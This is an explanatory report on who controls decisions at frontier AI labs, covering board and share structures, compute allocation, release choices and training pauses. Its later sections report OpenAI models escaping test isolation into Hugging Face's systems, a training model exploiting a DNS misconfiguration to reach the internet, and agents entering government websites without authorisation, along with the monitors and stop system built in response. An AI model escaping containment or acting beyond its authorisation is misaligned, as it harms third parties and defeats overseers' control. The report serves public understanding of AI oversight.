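# Who Decides on Frontier AI: What Is Built, What Is Released and What Work Is Automated

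## The decisions, the people who take them and how to tell who decides

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that it would not release a new AI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, gave the reasons in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, but did not name the person or body that made the decision.

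GPT-6.1 Astra was a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. An AI lab is a company or division that trains such models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. There are few of these labs, and in each a small group decides what to train, whether anyone outside may use the result, and on what conditions. People disagree about whether this is sensible. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that no private company should judge whether its own potentially dangerous product is safe enough for the public. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who formerly oversaw AI policy in the Trump administration, takes roughly the opposite view, also reported by CBS News, that the companies themselves should manage any safety risks. Both positions rest on assumptions about how a lab makes decisions,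 and those assumptions are often vague.

A model builder is anyone whose choices determine what a lab trains. This includes research leaders, the people who allocate computing power and those who write down how a model should behave. OpenAI sets out its models' intended behaviour in a public document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* also reports that the company admitted its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, so model builders can decide how a model should behave without achieving that behaviour.

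A release decider is the person or body that can approve, limit, delay or stop the use of a model. This may be a chief executive, a board committee or, in some cases, a government.

An automation planner decides whether AI does a task alone (automation) or helps a person do it (augmentation). Any firm that uses AI has automation planners, including the AI labs. A manager at an insurer, for example, might let software settle small claims alone and have staff settle large ones with its help. OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and described this as a first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Whoever approved that was both building a model and automating research work.

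One person can hold several of these roles. Until 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also sat on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board committee that oversees the company's safety decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that observers saw his departure as a step towards the committee's independence. OpenAI listed Adam D'Angelo as a member when it made the committee independent. He was also chief executive of the website Quora, where he would have made his own decisions about automation.

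### The chain of decisions

The decisions come in a rough order, and GPT-6 Astra involved all of them. Before a model exists, somebody provides money and somebody appoints the people who will spend it. Those people then divide up computing power, which is so scarce that giving chips to one project means taking them from another. OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run to that date, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) at a site in Texas. Safety work draws on the same supply. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

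Training also involves decisions, including when to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company afterwards paused certain frontier training for two weeks, held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model by the lab's own staff and systems. Outsiders tend to overlook it because the model is not yet on sale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats it as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, so a model can do damage well before anyone decides to release it.

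On 1 September OpenAI announced that it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It had also concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems. OpenAI then chose to give a limited set of organisations access first, with paying customers to follow within days, and to keep the most advanced cybersecurity abilities with a small group of testers. This is staged access, which means giving some users a model, or its riskier abilities, before others or instead of them. An employer, rather than the lab, makes the last decision when it chooses which of its tasks the model will do.

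Each step limits the ones after it. The lab has already spent the money and computing power on a model before anyone decides whether to release it, and withholding the model does not recover them. Jackson notes that OpenAI intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the version it withheld. The steps also do not always happen in order, since OpenAI restarted a run on 28 August for future versions of a model it had not yet released.

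At every step there are five powers, which different people may hold: to propose an option, to give advice that the decider may ignore, to decide, to veto a decision before it takes effect, and to reverse it afterwards. The table shows a typical arrangement, though individual labs may differ.

| Step | Propose | Advise | Decide | Veto | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding and appointment | Chief executive, investors | Lawyers, bankers | Board; each investor for its own money | Holders of special voting rights | Board, by removing the chief executive |
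| Computing power | Research leaders | Finance and infrastructure staff | Chief executive or head of research | Board, for the largest contracts | The same leaders, by moving chips to other work |
| Training | Research teams | Safety and security staff | Research leaders | Chief executive | Research leaders or chief executive, by stopping the run |
| Internal use | Teams that want the model | Safety reviewers | Research or safety leaders | Chief executive | Security staff, by cutting off access |
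| Release | Product and research teams | Internal safety group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board committee | Board or chief executive, by withdrawing the model |
| Access terms | Product and sales staff | Legal and security staff | Company leadership | Government, where it has the power | Company leadership, by changing the terms |
| Adoption by employers | Managers, software sellers | Technical staff, workers | Employer | Regulators or unions, where they have the right | Employer, by giving the task back to staff |

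At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews evidence of risk and advises the company's leadership on releases. The SSC can delay a release until the company has put certain protections in place. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, so it is unclear which of them the group sees.

The power to reverse a decision is weaker than a veto because reversal has a cost. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a case in which a superior lets a subordinate start a project without approval and can stop it later at a cost *c*. She steps in only when the gain from switching to a better alternative exceeds *c*, so she lets some choices stand that she would have refused beforehand. Customers who have built their work around a model raise *c* for anyone who might want to withdraw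 it.

### Formal and real authority

In the same paper, Aghion and Tirole explain why even an accurate table of powers does not settle who decides. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. They observe that shareholders have formal power over a board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals. Formal and real authority can differ because a superior, who can always overrule a subordinate, will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

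Their model has a principal (here, a lab's leaders) and an agent (a team below them) who face several possible projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The leaders have probability *E* of learning what each project is worth, and the team has probability *e*. Investigating takes effort for both sides. If the leaders know, they pick the project they like best. If only the team knows, it recommends its own favourite and the leaders approve it, since choosing blindly would be worse. If neither knows, nothing goes ahead.

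The team therefore decides in effect in (1 − *E*)*e* of cases. Take leaders who inform themselves one time in five, so that *E* = 0.2, and a team that nearly always does, with *e* = 0.9:

(1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.72

The leaders make an informed choice in 20% of cases, the team decides in 72%, and no project goes forward in the remaining 8%. The leaders hold all the formal authority in every case. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any lab.

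A team's real authority does the leaders little harm if the team shares their aims. The model represents how far it shares them by α, the fraction of their best possible payoff *B* that the leaders can expect when the team gets its way. Before the cost of investigating, the leaders expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. With the figures above, this is about 0.85*B* when α = 0.9 and 0.56*B* when α = 0.5.

The arithmetic also shows why overrulings are a poor guide to who is in charge. In a simple version of the model, α is the chance that the leaders and the team prefer the same project. Leaders can knowingly overrule a team only when both have studied the projects, which happens in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, and they will want to only when they disagree with the team. With α = 0.5, they overrule the team in 9% of cases. An observer who counted nine overrulings in a hundred decisions might conclude that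 the leaders mostly agreed with their staff, when in most of the hundred decisions the leaders had no independent view.

Leaders cannot solve this just by investigating everything, because the more often they step in, the less a team gains from finding good projects and the less it looks for them. Aghion and Tirole find that some overload at the top can be worthwhile, because it reassures subordinates that their initiative will count. Overload still moves real authority downwards, and so does urgency, because leaders check less thoroughly when a product will soon lose its value. A launch date puts a lab under this kind of pressure and favours whoever has already done the analysis. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October.

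The model fits some of a lab's decisions better than others. It describes a search in which nobody knows the right answer beforehand, much like a research team working out what to propose for the next training run. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking improves the subordinate's conduct. A safety review against a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards) looks more like monitoring, so the case for leaders standing back to protect initiative is weaker there.

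If one of the possible projects would do them real harm, leaders who know little can also use their formal authority to refuse to approve anything until the team rules that project out. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and a release decider who insists on one is using much the same method. The method requires what the two economists call hard information, which the other side can verify. Soft information serves only as a suggestion, so a leader who gets nothing else has to trust the team again.

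### How to tell who decided

Five questions bring most of this to bear on a particular decision.

1. Who wrote the options? In the model, the side without formal authority chooses which of its findings to pass on. A chief executive who has to pick between launching on Tuesday and launching a fortnight later has lost part of the decision to whoever drew up the choice.

2. Who held the evidence? The SSC oversees OpenAI's releases, but under the arrangements that OpenAI announced, company leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations. Outside assessors can loosen that dependence. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026, and they will see some of the material its own researchers use. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged.

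3. Who could say no? The person needs the right to refuse and enough time and knowledge to use it. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the papers before getting involved usually end up approving the annual report.

4. Who has ever said no? Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, said in remarks that Fortune published that it can request delays to a release, but he declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or mitigate one, citing confidentiality. Even a confirmed zero would be ambiguous. The committee might never have had cause, or might have lacked the facts, or staff might have dropped proposals they expected it to reject. Anyone who counts refusals has to allow for such self-censorship.

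5. Who bears the cost? A lab that holds back a model can lose customers, and Jackson points to users who promised to switch to Anthropic after OpenAI's announcement. A lab that releases too early can leave the damage with organisations that had no part in the choice. If a decision regularly favours the people who recommended it, that is some evidence that they were the ones who made it.

The answers depend on the quality of the records behind them. A written policy is evidence of who had formal authority while it was in force. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a frontier safety policy, a lab's published rules for testing models for severe risks and for the safeguards they need before use. It describes who advises, who decides and who can reverse a decision at OpenAI. But that version dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it by August 2026. The text alone also can't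 show whether anyone followed it.

A company statement is better evidence of what the company did and when, because it publicly commits the company to claims that others may later test. It usually gives little evidence of who made the decisions. In *Path to Astra*, for example, OpenAI uses "we" as the subject of nearly every sentence reporting the pause in training, the restart and the judgement that the safeguards were sufficient.

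Sworn testimony can identify the people behind that "we". Witnesses under oath risk a penalty for lying and may face questions from a hostile lawyer, which makes their testimony the most promising source on who proposed something, who objected and who gave way. But it covers only what the case is about, and it may come years later from people with reputations to protect. Courts sometimes have to determine who controlled a decision to settle who is liable for the harm. Aghion and Tirole suggest reading the courts' findings as indirect evidence of real authority.

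An unnamed source may disclose what nobody will say on the record, such as a quarrel before a launch. The reader cannot judge how close the source was to the events or what they wanted from the story, so a single anonymous account is a lead to follow up, and a second independent account or a document makes it much more credible. Press reports and company statements also sometimes conflict. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and the company's reply that the team remained. Without an organisation chart or a named witness, an outsider can establish little more than that the two accounts conflict.

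## Who appoints, funds and can remove the people in charge

Outsiders can learn who appoints whom more easily than most of what happens inside a lab, because companies must record it in charters and regulatory filings. One way to trace control is to start with the chief executive and work upwards. The board of directors can usually dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders usually elect the board, though some shares carry many votes and others carry none. The people at the top are those whom nobody else elects, such as a founder with most of the votes or trustees who choose their own successors. Investors and suppliers have to be examined separately, because a lab may depend heavily on a company that has no vote in it.

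### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI adopted this arrangement in October 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company had originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed course after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Both officials supervise charities, and both set conditions for allowing the new plan.

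The California Attorney General (2025) set out his conditions in a memorandum that OpenAI also signed. Under it, the Foundation holds a special class of stock that lets it alone appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but both states' documents describe the power to appoint, and not the power to remove, as "sole", so they do not rule out removal by other shareholders. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell its main assets or, with some exceptions, to issue new shares that can vote on directors.

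OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. This is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who must balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise letters against the restructuring, counted the rule among the restructuring's "silver linings".

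The Foundation keeps control only as long as it holds the special stock, and its own board decides whether to give that stock up. The board must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. He can hire experts to study the plan at the Foundation's expense, but he cannot veto it and would have to go to court if he objected.

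Only these officials and the courts have authority over the Foundation's directors. The Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors. They supervise the company's directors but may largely be the same people. Delaware's conditions require only that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board, including the chair of the SSC, the committee that can halt a release. California requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in whose interests they serve, which the company's own compliance chief helps to provide.

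Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, calls the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" in Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. He sees no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the business.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its prospectus describes an unusual division of votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale.

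Most of the power at Anthropic lies in two shares that bring their holders no money. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds one. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally has the right to elect and remove a majority of the board. Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders, holds the other share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on everything put to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors have one vote per share within the other 49.9%. Employees vote only on a few matters, and the shares set aside mainly for Anthropic's business partners carry almost no votes.

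NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot themselves dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. They would have to persuade the directors they elected to do it, or replace those directors with others who would.

A right to elect most of the board also gives trustees less control if they do not fill every seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October 2026, before the share sale. The trustees could fill four of its seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by the shareholders, with the chief executive, Amodei, breaking ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei and the other two shareholder directors could therefore have outvoted the trust's three on an ordinary question, even though the trust had the right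 to elect a majority. He would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal.

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such provision in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's agreement, which Anthropic had not published at the time. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

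The founders' special share was a late addition. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of the prospectus and finds no founder share in the first, where control lay with the trust. The share has no expiry date. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can direct the whole 50.1%. If the founders can't agree, Founder LLC has to split its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes, so the public would in effect decide. A tie becomes more likely once one founder leaves, because the other six could split three to three.

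Anthropic has also planned for most of them to leave. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms. With about a third of the seats up for election each year, a hostile buyer would need at least two annual elections to win a majority. The trust would keep its seats. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. thezvi expects the trust to run the company eventually, but sees it as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

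### Founders at Meta, Alphabet and xAI

At Meta and Alphabet, founders rely on shares that carry ten votes each. If a founder owns a fraction *f* of the voting shares, all of this kind, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder's portion of the votes is

10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*)

The founder's share of the votes passes one half once *f* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A founder with 14% of the shares has 1.4/2.26 of the votes, or about 62%. Mark Zuckerberg had roughly 14% of the shares and 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, so they controlled it only if they voted together.

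Founders with ten-vote shares lose voting power when they sell those shares or when the company issues new stock. Legal 500 reports that Meta drew up a recapitalisation to preserve Zuckerberg's control, and that opponents challenged it in Delaware's Court of Chancery in late October 2026. Anthropic's founders have avoided this problem because Founder LLC keeps 50.1% no matter how many ordinary shares they sell.

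Elon Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. SpaceX went public in June, and the offering concentrated power in Musk, its chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. xAI is now part of a larger company, as Google DeepMind is, so control rests with the parent's board and shareholders.

| Lab | Who elects the board | Who can dismiss the person in charge | Who can overrule that decision |
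|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's directors, who choose their own successors | OpenAI Group's board | The Foundation, by replacing the company's directors |
| Anthropic | The trust elects a majority; Founder LLC has most of the votes for the rest | Anthropic's board | The trust, by replacing its directors; founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom Page and Brin have most of the votes | Alphabet's chief executive | Alphabet's board; Page and Brin if they agree |
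| Meta | Shareholders, among whom Zuckerberg has most of the votes | Meta's board, on paper | Zuckerberg, by replacing the board |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, with Musk dominant | SpaceX's board, on paper | Musk, through his hold on SpaceX |

### The five days in November 2023

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. They answered to no shareholders and owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission. On 17 November four of the six directors, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Sam Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as OpenAI's president the same day.

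The directors had the formal authority to do this, but they soon had little control over what followed. By Monday they had appointed a second interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, had no seat on the board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. OpenAI's staff then sent the directors a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman there unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

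More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Employees had money at stake because a planned sale of their shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was in doubt. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

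In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors kept formal authority throughout but lost real authority within days. They could still choose who ran OpenAI, but they couldn't make employees work for that person. Microsoft couldn't vote to reinstate Altman, but Nadella's offer of jobs made leaving much less risky for employees. If the 700 people who threatened to resign had had nowhere to go and no computing power to continue their work, the directors could have resisted more easily.

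The outcome may also have depended on these particular directors. They gave the public almost no reasons for the dismissal, and a board with a detailed public case and a successor whom the staff respected might have held out. Sutskever's testimony partly supports this. In an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. OpenAI*, Musk's lawsuit against the company and Altman, he testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors at their request. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

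By his account, the directors depended on two senior executives for their evidence and misjudged everyone else's loyalties. This is one participant's account, given two years later, and he had reason to explain why he first supported the dismissal and then reversed himself. Better preparation would have helped with the evidence, but it is less clear that it would have changed the minds of employees who expected to lose money if the company collapsed.

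Musk, a co-founder and early donor, asked a court to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* reports that a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had sued too late. His lawyer planned to appeal, according to Eadicicco and Duffy (2026) in *OpenAI files for IPO*. Because the case was decided on timing, the outcome doesn't establish whether OpenAI's leaders had kept to the nonprofit's purpose. It does show how weak a donor's position can be, since Musk had helped to fund OpenAI but held no votes to change its course.

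### Money and chips as indirect vetoes

A supplier or investor has an indirect veto over a lab's decision when it can make that decision impractical by withholding something the lab needs. The veto is stronger the longer the lab would take to find a replacement and the less the supplier or investor would lose by refusing.

Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company in the October 2025 restructuring, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). That stake does not let Microsoft appoint directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints them. Fortune (2025) reported the other terms. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, which made Microsoft easier to replace. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so each company would suffer if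 the other ended the partnership. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verified arrival of artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. Those rights would give it a head start if it ever had to continue the work without OpenAI.

Investors gain similar influence each time a lab needs more money. Eadicicco and Duffy report that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Investors on that scale can influence a lab without board seats because they can decline to take part in the next round. A government might join them. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* described talks between OpenAI and the Trump administration in June 2026 about a federal stake.

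Anthropic's finances show that a lab can be free of its shareholders' votes and still depend on its suppliers. thezvi estimates that the company has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing and had $131 billion in cash before its share sale. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A private sale alongside it raised another $26 billion. Even if all of that money reached the company, it would have about $238 billion, or 30% of what it has promised to spend. The rest must come from customers, lenders or further investors.

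Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists the buyers in the private sale as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips or sell computing. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia had already agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $15 billion between them, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

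Having several suppliers weakens the veto of each. If Microsoft demanded tougher terms, Anthropic could try to buy more from Google. But most of the alternatives depend on TSMC, which manufactures advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, so a lab can have several cloud providers to choose from but little choice further up the supply chain. Self-censorship can hide supplier vetoes too, if a chief executive never proposes a plan that a supplier would refuse.

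### Whether a mission-bound board can hold out

The argument for boards like these is that someone must be able to turn down a profitable but dangerous product without shareholders removing them. OpenAI's mission-only rule and Anthropic's trust both give directors that protection in law. The 2025 restructuring is some evidence that a charitable mission can constrain a company, because OpenAI wanted to remove the nonprofit's oversight and failed. But two state officials stopped the change, which the nonprofit's own board had been prepared to allow.

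Anthropic's share sale also suggests that investors will fund a company they cannot control. The company warned in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions against investors' financial interests, but they still bought 980 million shares at $83 each, above the initial price range. The price rose by about a third when trading began. Investors may have paid so much because they do not expect the trust ever to cost them money.

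The best evidence for the view that such boards yield to capital is the OpenAI directors' failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Weissman's complaint that the nonprofit never imposed its values overlooks that attempt, but its failure supports his point. The people who defeated the directors were mostly employees, whose shares gave them much the same interest as outside investors. Anthropic's employees also own shares, and on thezvi's reading they hold the votes the founders would need to overrule the trust.

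Competition can also push a board to keep developing quickly, even without pressure from its own shareholders. thezvi notes that Anthropic says it will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. The founders' 50.1% protects them from investors who want faster growth, but not from competition with OpenAI or Google. A trustee who wanted the company to slow down would have to answer the same argument about competitors that an investor would make.

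## Deciding what to build and when to stop a training run

A lab's research leaders choose most of what it trains, and many of their decisions are about who gets computing power. The board can replace the people who run the lab, but it rarely chooses what they train.

### Choosing a direction and dividing the chips

Labs build a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a very large amount of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Research leaders decide how much to spend on each stage, and what they measure influences the choice. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that the company has for years judged its pretraining mainly by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Labs also choose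 some directions because of unexpected results. GPT-4 turned out to reason usefully when it wrote out its steps, and OpenAI produced its reasoning models by deliberately training that ability.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an October 2025 interview that Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, the head of its applications business, decided how to split the company's chips between research and products. He said Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, then divided the research share among projects.

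Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on running models for users. Most of the $5 billion went on experiments, trial runs and models that were never released, and only a minority on the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI based these estimates on press reports and public information about the models, not on OpenAI's accounts.

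The teams that run the experiments supply most of what research leaders know when they approve a large run. This gives the teams what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, meaning effective control over decisions, because a chief scientist who sees only the most promising result can't easily judge the ideas that staff dropped.

Final runs may also be smaller than outsiders expect. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far less. Some laws use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model.

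Products need chips too. In 2026 OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, although Disney had agreed in December 2025 to license characters for it and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The company gave up a well-known product and its users. If it had kept Sora, it would have run fewer experiments, because generating video takes a lot of computing, but nobody outside the company would have noticed the missing experiments.

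Safety research competes for the same computing power, and OpenAI once tried to fix its share in advance. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. If OpenAI's supply later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that the team never received that amount and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team. The pledge had no yearly schedule and no outside auditor, so Leike had little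 to point to when the company turned down a request.

OpenAI's newer commitments include monitoring that adds 20% to its computing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this as an overhead on development, so it should grow with the training it covers. Research into alignment, which means getting models to act as people intend, still has to compete with other projects for chips. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI also promised more computing for work on how its models reason, but gives no amount. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

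### Writing down how a model should behave

Staff at the labs write the documents that set a model's intended behaviour. Anthropic named Amanda Askell, one of its philosophers, as the main author of the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher there, wrote large parts of it. OpenAI's employees write the Model Spec. In 2025 the company surveyed about a thousand people on how its models should behave and changed some passages as a result, but it chose which suggestions to adopt.

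A document like this has no effect on a model until somebody turns it into training material. In one method, which Anthropic published in 2022, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. The lab then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks the answer in each pair that better fits the principles, and those choices are the basis for the score used in reinforcement learning.

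OpenAI described a related method in 2024. A model answers questions after being given the relevant rules, and a second model selects the answers that follow them best. OpenAI then trains the model on those answers with the rules removed, so that it learns to recall the rules itself. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a grading model that has the rules scores new answers.

Whoever picks the questions and sets up the grader therefore has much of the authority over the model's behaviour. If the document requires a model to respect its user's intentions, the grader's verdicts in thousands of cases determine what that means in practice. Other rewards can conflict with this aim, since a model that earns points for finishing difficult tasks may learn to keep going when it ought to stop. OpenAI's Saachi Jain described this tension in the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent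 but needed a better balance between persistence and unauthorised behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

### The August pause

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 followed from a choice about testing conditions. To measure the most a model can do, testers may switch off the safeguards that ordinary users encounter, since those could hide some of its abilities. They then depend on an isolated environment to contain the model. OpenAI concluded from later tests that its production safeguards would have prevented the breach. It also decided that it could not rely on isolation alone for highly capable models, IT之家 reports.

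OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. Altman gave the reasons publicly and Pachocki briefed reporters. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* lists two recent causes: the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. Because the Safety Advisory Group only advises, the leaders who announced the pause also had the formal authority to order it.

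The pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (RL) on models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Many research jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity also had to wait until they met a stricter security standard. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to test the new safeguards. The company restarted the large run after setting new requirements for the training environment's security and the model's alignment. On 1 September it was still holding back some small experiments.

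### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, 23 days after that restart, a research model in training exploited a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. It got past the isolation and gained limited internet access. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article in the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, adds that the model contacted an outside chatbot and that a second model monitoring the training caught it.

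OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that left the judgement to the company. According to IT之家's report on OpenAI's post of 18 November, the stop lasted 11 days and training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. At the time, NPR gave a somewhat different cause, linking the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had entered government websites without authorisation. Both causes may have contributed, though the later account is more specific about dates.

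The August requirements had included better isolation and network controls, and OpenAI had judged them good enough to restart training. That judgement was at least partly wrong. But the monitoring worked, and it is probably why the company could respond quickly.

OpenAI has since changed how it stops a run. Previously, a shutdown could depend on how each research team had built its job. Now a central system called Control Room gives each job an identifier, and the software that runs the models needs its permission to produce output. Once somebody orders a stop, the job's output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the models it covers stop as well. The monitoring model can now send the stop order itself, so the people who configure it and set its sensitivity have some control over when training halts.

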